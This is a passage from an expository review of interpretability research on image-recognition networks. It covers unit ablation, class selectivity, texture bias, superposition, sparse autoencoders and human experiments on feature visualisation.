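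This is unusually strong evidence, since a vague or mistaken account of the method is very unlikely to have produced a working detector. However, the artificial units were less robust to colour and texture than the trained ones, according to the newsletter, so the program left out part of what training had achieved. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights whose role was not understood. And a comparison on drawn curves can't reveal a second, unrelated stimulus that excites only the trained units. Olah and colleagues accept that such a stimulus could exist, but argue that it would have to be rare or have a weak effect.

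### Why late layers are harder

Two numbers, angle and radius, describe most of what matters about a simple curve. But a dog's head can vary in breed, fur, lighting, pose and expression, and nobody knows how to list all the relevant dimensions. *Zoom In* suggests using a 3D model to show a dog's head from different angles, which would cover one of these dimensions.

Symmetry also helps less with later units. Once the researchers understood the unit for one angle, they largely understood the other nine. The newsletter estimates that symmetries of this kind reduced the amount to be understood about fiftyfold. Some later units come in left-facing and right-facing pairs, but that only halves the work. Units with several meanings also make connections harder to interpret. If two connected units respond to five things each, the connection between them has 25 possible interpretations.

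Choosing words to describe what a unit detects becomes harder in mixed4a, the layer directly after mixed3b. Unit 406 in that layer seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, but also to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans viewed from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think "tilted circle" describes it better than "curve", and they admit that such decisions are partly subjective.

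In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 InceptionV1 units quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. These figures are the researchers' own judgement, and most of the 3,000 units were not put through tests like those used on the curve units. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to study the curve family for a week, but it took them months.

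*Zoom In* argues that weights remain informative even when drawings become impractical. Its main example is a group of units for dogs' heads. Over several layers, one set detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each set has negative weights into the other. A later unit has positive weights from both, so it responds to heads facing either way. A researcher can check such an interpretation by changing the network and seeing whether the predicted error occurs. When Olah's team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

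### Selective units and overall accuracy

Ablating, or removing, a unit usually means setting its activation to zero for every image. This tests whether the network uses the unit, which is the third claim distinguished in the first section. If a network relies on its selective units, one might expect removing them to harm its performance more than removing other units would.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found no such pattern. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, removed the units one at a time, and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

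In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed none. In the ResNet-50, removing highly selective units also did no more damage than removing others. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes, gave similar results.

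The study mainly asked why some networks classify new images better than others. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As units were removed, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, those that did best on new images also tended to lose the least accuracy when units were removed. Morcos and colleagues suggested that networks that do well on new images don't depend on single units, and that studying selective units or optimising images for them may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves.

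Curves occur in photographs of almost every class, so a perfect curve detector could have a class selectivity index close to zero. These correlations are therefore not evidence against such a detector.

### Damage to particular classes

Removing a unit can also greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

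The averaging explains why such losses hardly register. Compare two imaginary units in a network with 365 classes:

| | Worst-affected class | Every other class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised unit removed | −50 points | 0 | −0.14 points |
| General unit removed | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |

Removing the general unit does more than three times as much damage overall, although no class depends on it heavily. If selective units tend to be specialised, selectivity could correlate negatively with overall damage and positively with damage to the worst-affected class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found both correlations, confirming the earlier result for overall accuracy.

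With 365 classes and only 200 test images per class, the worst-affected class could show a large drop in accuracy by chance. To control for this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, making each new direction a mixture of many units. The rotation is reversible, so it loses no information. They removed one mixed direction at a time, reversed the rotation and measured accuracy again. The worst-affected class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit. This held in both AlexNet and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The damage from removing units was therefore not just noise, and the units carried more specialised information than arbitrary directions.

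Selectivity also helps to predict which class will lose the most accuracy when a unit is removed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the selectivity scores of units from three copies of AlexNet, then tested it on two other copies. It identified this class in 38% of cases, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses among 365 classes. It was still wrong in most cases, so selectivity is only a rough guide to which class depends most on a unit. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

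The two studies therefore differ much less in their measurements than in their conclusions. In both, removing one selective unit barely changed overall accuracy. But the effect on bedroom accuracy is the relevant result for understanding how the network recognises bedrooms.

### A few units per class

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extended this to groups of units. David Bau and colleagues used a VGG trained on the same 365 scene classes and ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much the removal of each one hurt a given class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on separate images. For ski resorts, the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The test was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, with both groups counting equally, so that guessing would score 50%:

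| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the drop from 81.4% to 53.5% means that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts before the removal and about 7% afterwards. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

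The researchers chose these units by how much damage their removal caused, without regard to what they detected, yet the top four for ski resorts detect recognisable things. More generally, the units that ranked among the four most important for many classes also matched human concepts best. No single unit in this layer represents a ski resort. The network recognises one from a combination of units for snow, mountains and so on, each of which can also help with other scenes. The scene therefore has a distributed code, although the code for some of its parts is local.

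The same study intervened on a network that generates pictures, where a unit helps to produce an object instead of detecting it. Removing 20 "tree" units from a generator of church scenes erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network filled the spaces with the parts of buildings that the trees would have hidden. Activating 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. Because the interventions worked in both directions, the link between these units and objects is unlikely to be only a correlation, though a generator's units may not be a good guide to a classifier's.

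Later work examined single connections rather than units. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* scored AlexNet's connections by how much they contributed to each of the 1,000 category units, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. Keeping a median of 5% of the connections preserved 85% of the original performance on the study's own measure. Andrade (2025) describes a method of this kind that estimates each contribution from gradients and averages it over images. As few as four images per category gave a stable ranking.

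### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a basic weakness of ablation in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so the result can't show whether the network had to learn such a unit. Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. If a network has six lamp units, for instance, removing one may have little effect.

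Leavitt and Morcos instead changed what the network learned. They added the average class selectivity index of the units, *S*, to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α*S*

With a negative α, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it. A positive α rewards selectivity. The researchers left the output layer out of *S*, because it has to be selective. These are the results for a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

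| Training | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Against selectivity (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| More strongly against (α = −3) | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary |
| For selectivity (α = 5) | Higher than ordinary | About 25% |

An index of 0.35 means that a unit responds about twice as strongly to its most activating class as to the others on average. At 0.12, the ratio is only about 1.3. The network's units could therefore lose most of their modest class selectivity without making the network less accurate. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could fall by a factor of 20 with a drop in accuracy of about two percentage points. Even a small reward for selectivity reduced accuracy.

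Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity, to test whether the networks had only moved the selectivity from single units to directions, which the penalty did not measure. The maximum selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved. But in the last two convolutional layers, close to the output, this maximum hardly changed. The networks still had directions there that separated the classes well, even though the single units did not.

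The ski resort results from Bau and colleagues showed that an ordinary network depends on a small set of units for each class. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network trained differently can be equally accurate without much of that specialisation. These results are compatible, because a unit can be essential to one network without being essential to the task. However, Leavitt and Morcos's finding rules out the stronger view that good image recognition requires units that stand for single classes.

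It is less clear how far this extends to units for parts of a scene. A snow unit that was equally active for ten of 365 scene classes and inactive for the rest would have an index of 0.95, so the penalty would discourage it almost as much as a unit for a single class. The penalty would have little effect on a curve detector.

### A repetition on a larger network

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, repeated both kinds of experiment on ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and followed the networks through training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next three to five epochs in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last part.

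They removed more and more units, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. In the early and middle parts of the network, random removal did more harm throughout training, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. In the last part, removing selective units first did more harm. Morcos and colleagues found no such relationship in the late layers of their own ResNet-50, but they removed units one at a time. This could explain the difference if several units carry the same information about a class, because removing one might then have little effect while removing all of them has a large one. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

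Results on the effect of selectivity during training also conflict. When Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, the network became clearly less accurate. Starting the penalty at the fifth epoch made little difference. Yet Leavitt and Morcos found that a selectivity penalty made their ResNet18 more accurate. The studies used different networks and datasets and penalised different layers, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflict.

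To explain the early peak, Ranadive and colleagues suggest that class-selective units in early layers may serve as crude shortcuts at the start of training, when the network's layers produce similar representations. In their account, the network later learns better solutions, and the selective units in these layers remain from the earlier stage. If so, some of the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network reflect how it learned more than how it now works.

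### Texture and shape

Even when a network needs a unit that responds to an object, the unit may be responding to the object's surface texture. In the ski-resort example, snow and trees have characteristic textures, and removing the units that detect them hurts the network whether those units respond to a tree's outline or to its leaves. *Zoom In* notes that people often lack the words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object.

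Weights provide some evidence that certain units respond to layout. In InceptionV1, a car unit in mixed4c has positive weights from window units at the top of its receptive field and from wheel units at the bottom. The units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. A detector that only added up patches of fur and glass would not need this spatial arrangement.

The classifier's final answer may still depend more on texture than on shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures whose shape and texture conflict. They used a program that repaints one image in the style of another, for instance to give a cat the skin of an elephant. The pictures came from 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, a ResNet-50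 about 22%, and GoogLeNet, the network with the curve and car units, about 31%.

The networks could have produced such a result even if they had units for shape. Suppose that units for outlines add 2 to the score for "cat" and units for surfaces add 3 to the score for "elephant". The network answers "elephant", although its outline units have responded correctly to the cat. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the hidden layers of such networks contain more information about shape than their answers reflect. An optimised image of a cat's head shows what can excite a unit, but not how much that unit affects the answer when other units support a different one.

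The preference for texture comes largely from the training data. In ordinary photographs, texture and shape nearly always agree, so a network can rely on texture and lose little accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape about 81% of the time.

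Larger models have moved much closer to people's preference for shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported that its largest model chose the shape 87% of the time, without training on repainted pictures. Models that combine vision and language vary more. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that such models often favour shape more than the image networks inside them do, though less than people do. Changing only the wording of the question could move the share of shape answers from 49% to 72%.

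## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Researchers visualise units partly because each unit gives a single number, which they can use to rank images or maximise by optimising an image. A direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units, also gives a single number, so researchers can visualise it in the same two ways. A layer of 256 units has infinitely many directions, so focusing on the 256 units only makes sense if there is something special about them.

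### Random directions and rotated layers

Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned in 2013 whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in the space of activations. They collected the images that most excited single units in a late layer of AlexNet and of a network for handwritten digits, then did the same for random directions. The images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as much as those for a unit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a similar result from 2021 for the language model BERT.

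Random directions can have coherent top images because similar pictures produce similar patterns of activation. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1 for photographs of dogs, 1 and 3 for photographs of cars, and lower values for all other photographs. The mixture 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 is then 3.0 for dogs and 2.6 for cars. Its top images all show dogs, as unit 1's do, but its values for dogs and cars differ by only 0.4, compared with 2 for unit 1.

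Szegedy's test shows that similar top images are weak evidence that a unit is more meaningful than a random direction, but it doesn't show that units and random directions behave alike at lower activations. Network Dissection can test that because it compares activations with labelled pixels across a whole dataset.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues multiplied the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet by a random rotation, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if most directions matched a concept. Partial rotations reduced the number less, and full rotations also reduced it in two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

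The rotation is reversible, so it removes no information, and later layers can learn to use the rotated activations. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the last three layers of an AlexNet from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones.

The drop in detectors shows that units in these networks match human concepts much more often than random directions do. However, the comparison was only with random directions. Some carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than any unit does. (Whether people find directions easier to interpret is a separate question, which requires experiments on people.)

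In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why features might line up with individual units. A network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes this alignment more likely but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues call the units in such layers a "privileged basis".

### Cat faces and car fronts

Some units clearly don't stand for one thing. *Zoom In* describes unit 55 of mixed4e, a late layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, so Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that the unit responds to something subtle they share, such as a pair of shiny round shapes.

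The car unit in mixed4c, which combines windows and wheels, has no counterpart in the next layer. Its weights instead connect it to several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network therefore mixes cars with dogs after it has already separated them, which suggests that such mixing is not simply a failure to tell cars from animals.

Olah and colleagues think a network saves units by having one unit respond to several unrelated things. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, one unit can respond to both, and later layers can use the other units to distinguish them. They called this packing of features superposition.

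### How two units can encode three features

Consider a layer with two units and three features, *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, each with a strength between 0 and 1:

unit 1 = *f*₁ + 0.7*f*₃

unit 2 = *f*₂ + 0.7*f*₃

A unit in the next layer could add the two activations, subtract 1, and output zero if the result is negative. These are the activations when the features present are at full strength:

| Features in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Next-layer unit |
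|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *f*₂ only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *f*₃ only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that each natural photograph contains only one of the features. No photograph of *f*₃ can then activate unit 1 above 0.7. If 1,000 photographs contain *f*₁, with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 300 of them exceed 0.7. The top 100 images for unit 1 will therefore all show *f*₁, with no sign that the unit also responds to *f*₃.

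Photographs with activations of 0.6 to 0.7 would reveal the second feature, which is another reason to look at the whole range. The cut-off can also change what the unit appears to respond to. All photographs above 0.72 show *f*₁, whereas those above 0.65 show both features. Zhou, Luo and colleagues, who sampled images from a distribution instead of optimising a single image, describe this sensitivity to the cut-off as a general weakness of searching a dataset for examples.

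An optimised image has the opposite problem, because the search can put *f*₁ and *f*₃ into the same picture. This raises unit 1 to 1.7, although no photograph takes it above 1. The result may look like a single strange object. Nguyen and colleagues found an AlexNet unit whose optimised image often combined a yellow dog with a bathtub, regardless of the starting image. They did not know what the unit represented, so superposition is only one possible explanation.

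The next-layer unit in the table detects *f*₃ correctly when only one feature is present, but it responds more strongly to *f*₁ and *f*₂ together than it ever does to *f*₃ alone. Elhage and colleagues call such unwanted effects interference. If each feature appears independently in 1% of images, the error hardly matters because *f*₁ and *f*₂ coincide in only 0.01% of them, but if each appears in half the images, they coincide in a quarter.

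Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

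Two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, because a single number can be positive for one and negative for the other. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so reading out one feature also picks up about 31% of each neighbour. The final nonlinear step can remove small errors of this kind. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

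These experiments show that superposition is possible and more likely when features are rare, though Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also points out. Suppose unit 1 is *f*₁ + *f*₂ and unit 2 is *f*₁ − *f*₂. Both units are polysemantic, but there are only two features, and half the sum of the units recovers *f*₁ exactly. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic units also arise in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

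*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a unit in a CLIP model that responds to circles and squares but only weakly to a triangle, and treats this as strong evidence of superposition. But the unit could equally be part of a rotated code without superposition, or it could respond to a property that circles and squares share.

### Searching for directions with sparse autoencoders

If features correspond to directions, researchers need a way to find them. Standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are units, which is too few if there is superposition. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed one way to search for meaningful directions, together with an automatic measure of how interpretable they are. The most common approach is the sparse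 autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions *d*ᵢ and rewrites each activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, and the *a*'s say how active each item on the list is. None of them can be negative. Training minimises

‖*x* − reconstruction‖² + λ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few items are active for each image.

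In the example with two units, a photograph of *f*₃ gives the activations (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder could represent this as 0.7 of unit 1's direction plus 0.7 of unit 2's, for a total activity of 1.4. If it also has a direction for the diagonal between them, it needs only that one, with an activity of 0.99. The penalty therefore favours learning a separate direction for *f*₃. But it also favours representing an image of *f*₁ and *f*₂ together, which gives (1, 1), as a strong case of *f*₃.

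Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. For mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve units, the autoencoder produced eight times as many features as there were units in its input. These features included close matches for the known curve units and new detectors for several of the missing angles. The new detectors responded to drawn curves in much the same way as the units did. The layer therefore contained information about these curves that nobody would have found by examining units one at a time.

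The autoencoders also split some units that had been hard to interpret. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorise split into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and other patterns. Another, which detected boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

A unit that responded to curves at two very different angles split into two single-curve detectors and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double-curve detector was a flaw of the autoencoder. When she increased the penalty λ, it became weaker and the single-curve detectors became stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

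Gorton called the work a very early report and presented examples, not a systematic count. She trained the main autoencoder for mixed3b on only one of the layer's parallel branches because she assumed each feature would stay within a branch. After a later test on the whole layer, she judged that many features are probably spread across branches, although curve detectors were among those most concentrated on the branch she had used. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers as well, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer would miss.

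Zhou, Luo and colleagues applied a transcoder to DINOv3, a much newer network. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a layer's computation. Images for one of its features suggested hearts, and images for another suggested wings. They stress that these names are their own summaries, not established labels. Directions, like units, need testing before anyone can say what they detect.

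Sparse autoencoders can also score well without finding the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. This autoencoder scored almost as well as a fully trained one on several common tests. As in Szegedy's result, random directions appeared meaningful on tests that were too easy.

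The length of the list causes another difficulty. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes separately, with six directions. A sparse autoencoder with a longer list might learn nine items, such as "red circle" and "blue square", because training favours one active item per image over two. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives this example. It adds that a long enough list could have one item for every image, which would be extremely sparse but would explain nothing.

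### Splitting a unit without changing the network

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so replacing them with its reconstruction can make the network less accurate. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid this loss by dividing each polysemantic unit into subunits whose outputs add up to the original sum, before any nonlinear function. The procedure has four steps:

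1. Collect the image regions that excite the unit most.
2. For each region, multiply every activation in the previous layer by its weight into the unit. This shows which inputs caused the response.
3. Group regions with similar causes. A clustering program chooses the number of groups.
4. Create one subunit per group and divide the original weights among them. If an input clearly matters more to some groups than to the others, only their subunits receive its weight. Otherwise all subunits share it equally.

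Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 from a fur detector, 3 from a wheel detector and 1 from an edge detector. It responds most strongly to cats, because of their fur, and to cars, because of their wheels, while edges contribute equally to both responses. The unit can be split into a cat subunit with weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and a car subunit with weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. For a cat image in which the fur and edge detectors both output 1, the subunits output 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original unit's output of 3.

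Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They measured how similar a unit's top images were to each other, and how well a single concept predicted its activation across a whole dataset. Higher is better in every column:

| Version of the layer | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
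| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

Two of the autoencoders had less coherent top images than the original units, so searching for directions doesn't always help. The better autoencoders gave much clearer features but lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. DUNE's features were clearer still on these two measures, and it lost no accuracy. On a third measure, in which AI models judged the top images, DUNE came second to a simpler method that lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

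DUNE was also more consistent. Its subunits from separate runs on the same data were 92% similar on average, compared with 87% for the archetypal autoencoder, which is designed for stability. Bağcı and colleagues also suppressed the subunits most responsible for a chosen object, such as a cake, in a model that writes captions. This removed the object from the caption and preserved more of the other content than suppressing original units or autoencoder features did.

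DUNE reproduces the original activations exactly, but this does not show that it divided the units correctly, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original would do the same. The evidence for the subunits comes from the other measures and the caption test. The method starts from the strongest activations, so in the example with two units, it would find only *f*₁ in unit 1 unless it collected enough regions to reach the weaker responses to *f*₃. If it did, it would probably create one subunit for *f*₃ from unit 1 and another from unit 2. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that different units can produce such duplicates.

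### Features that may not be directions

All these methods assume that a feature is a direction and that its strength is the distance along that direction. The essay on the "strong" feature hypothesis distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions, which it describes as well supported, from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Finding more features represented as directions does little to establish the strong claim.

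Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect networks to store features as directions. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in a single step. Reading a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers.

But the nonlinear function complicates this. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations up or down can switch later units on or off. In the example with two units, *f*₃ at full strength gives the next-layer unit an activation of 0.4, but *f*₃ at half strength gives zero, even though the direction is the same. To know what an activation does, one may need to know how far along the direction it lies and which later units it switches on.

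A direction might also have no meaning that people can recognise in images. The essay compares this with a variable that counts repetitions in a computer program, which has a definite role but matches nothing in the program's input or output. Top-activating images would not explain such a direction. Some knowledge may also have no direction of its own. For example, a network could move a chess knight correctly by using many small heuristics, without storing the rule anywhere. The essay is mainly about language models and offers these as possibilities, not as findings about vision networks.

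### Why researchers still study units

Units have a practical advantage over directions because the network already defines them. Two researchers who examine unit 55 of the same network are examining the same thing, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer may produce different sets of directions. A researcher can also remove a unit directly, without first training a second network that may introduce errors. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* defends the study of units by pointing out that many interpretable ones appear in state-of-the-art networks, but it acknowledges that the method depends on such units emerging during training.

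A search through individual units can also be enough to find useful matches. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports a search for selective units in a network that makes predictions from tables of medical data. A simple comparison of every unit with every diagnosis found statistically significant matches for two of four tasks, but none of the matching units came close to responding to one diagnosis alone.

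The curve detectors are stronger evidence that units can be the right thing to study. Gorton's autoencoder could have found directions quite different from the ten curve units, but it found close matches for them, along with more curve detectors. The earlier work on units had described the family correctly but missed some of its members.

Even critics of analysing networks unit by unit often define features in terms of units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. On this definition, polysemantic units arise because a network has too few units for its features, but whether larger networks have fewer polysemantic units has to be tested.

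The case for interpreting individual units is weakest in layers where the network applies no nonlinear function to each unit separately. The main example is the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Rotating all its axes and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect a single axis there to be more meaningful than any other direction.

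## Experiments on people

Feature visualisation only works if people learn something from the pictures. Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how strongly a new image will excite it, so researchers have tested the pictures by asking people to make such predictions. Klindt and colleagues defend this test as a practical substitute for a definition of "interpretable", because attempts to define even everyday categories by strict conditions tend to fail.

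### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind on units in the middle of a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1 on one side of a screen and nine that excite it least on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. Participants had to pick the one that excites the channel more, a forced choice with no "don't know" option. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or images optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues.

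Guessing gives 50%, and people who saw no reference images did little better. With optimised images people were right in 82% of trials, and with photographs in 92%. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. If a person knows the answer in a share *k* of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

so *k* = 2*a* − 1. By this estimate, the ten participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimised images and in 84% with photographs.

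Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised by the result. Participants did not do significantly better on units hand-picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, which partly answers the worry that published examples make the method look better than it is. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. The number of images mattered more. Given a single strongly exciting image, people scored 64% if it was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph. Given nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images, they scored 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Articles about networks often print one optimised image per unit, the least informative of these arrangements.

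Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because participants were also choosing between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That seems right for most purposes, but the experiment doesn't test whether optimised images better reveal responses to things that nobody photographs. It also tested only one optimisation method, and MACO and VITAL came later.

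### What a high score can hide

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to find out how much the pictures can help at best. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made it harder by keeping the same reference images but having people choose between two photographs that produced less extreme activations in the unit, starting at the 99th percentile. Even at that level, accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimised images as references it fell almost to 50%.

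A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so it is hardly a borderline case. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the images that activate the unit most might show something different from the rest, which would make the harder task unfair. They found no separate cluster of high activations and concluded that the task was fair. However, a smooth distribution can hide a second feature. In the earlier example, the unit's top 100 images all show *f*₁, although it also responds moderately to *f*₃. Whether or not the unit has a second feature, people had learned what its top images look like but not how it responds to most others.

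The forced choice also lets people answer by elimination. Suppose the nine strongly exciting images have no obvious theme, while several of the weakly exciting ones show corn. If one of the two photographs shows corn, it is probably the wrong one, so the participant can choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They kept the weakly exciting reference images but replaced the strongly exciting ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what excites it. If participants had relied only on the strongly exciting images, their accuracy should have been 50%. They scored 60.0% on units from a ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people,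 1,840 trials). Both results are too far above 50% to be luck. The true chance level of a forced-choice task therefore depends on the network and has to be measured.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

If optimised images separate the features that excite a unit from those that merely occur alongside them, people who have seen the images should be better at telling which part of a photograph the unit depends on. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with InceptionV1.

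They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. In one copy the square lay where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. Fifty people recruited online did the task with each kind of reference image, and the two lead researchers did it too:

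| Reference images | Online participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

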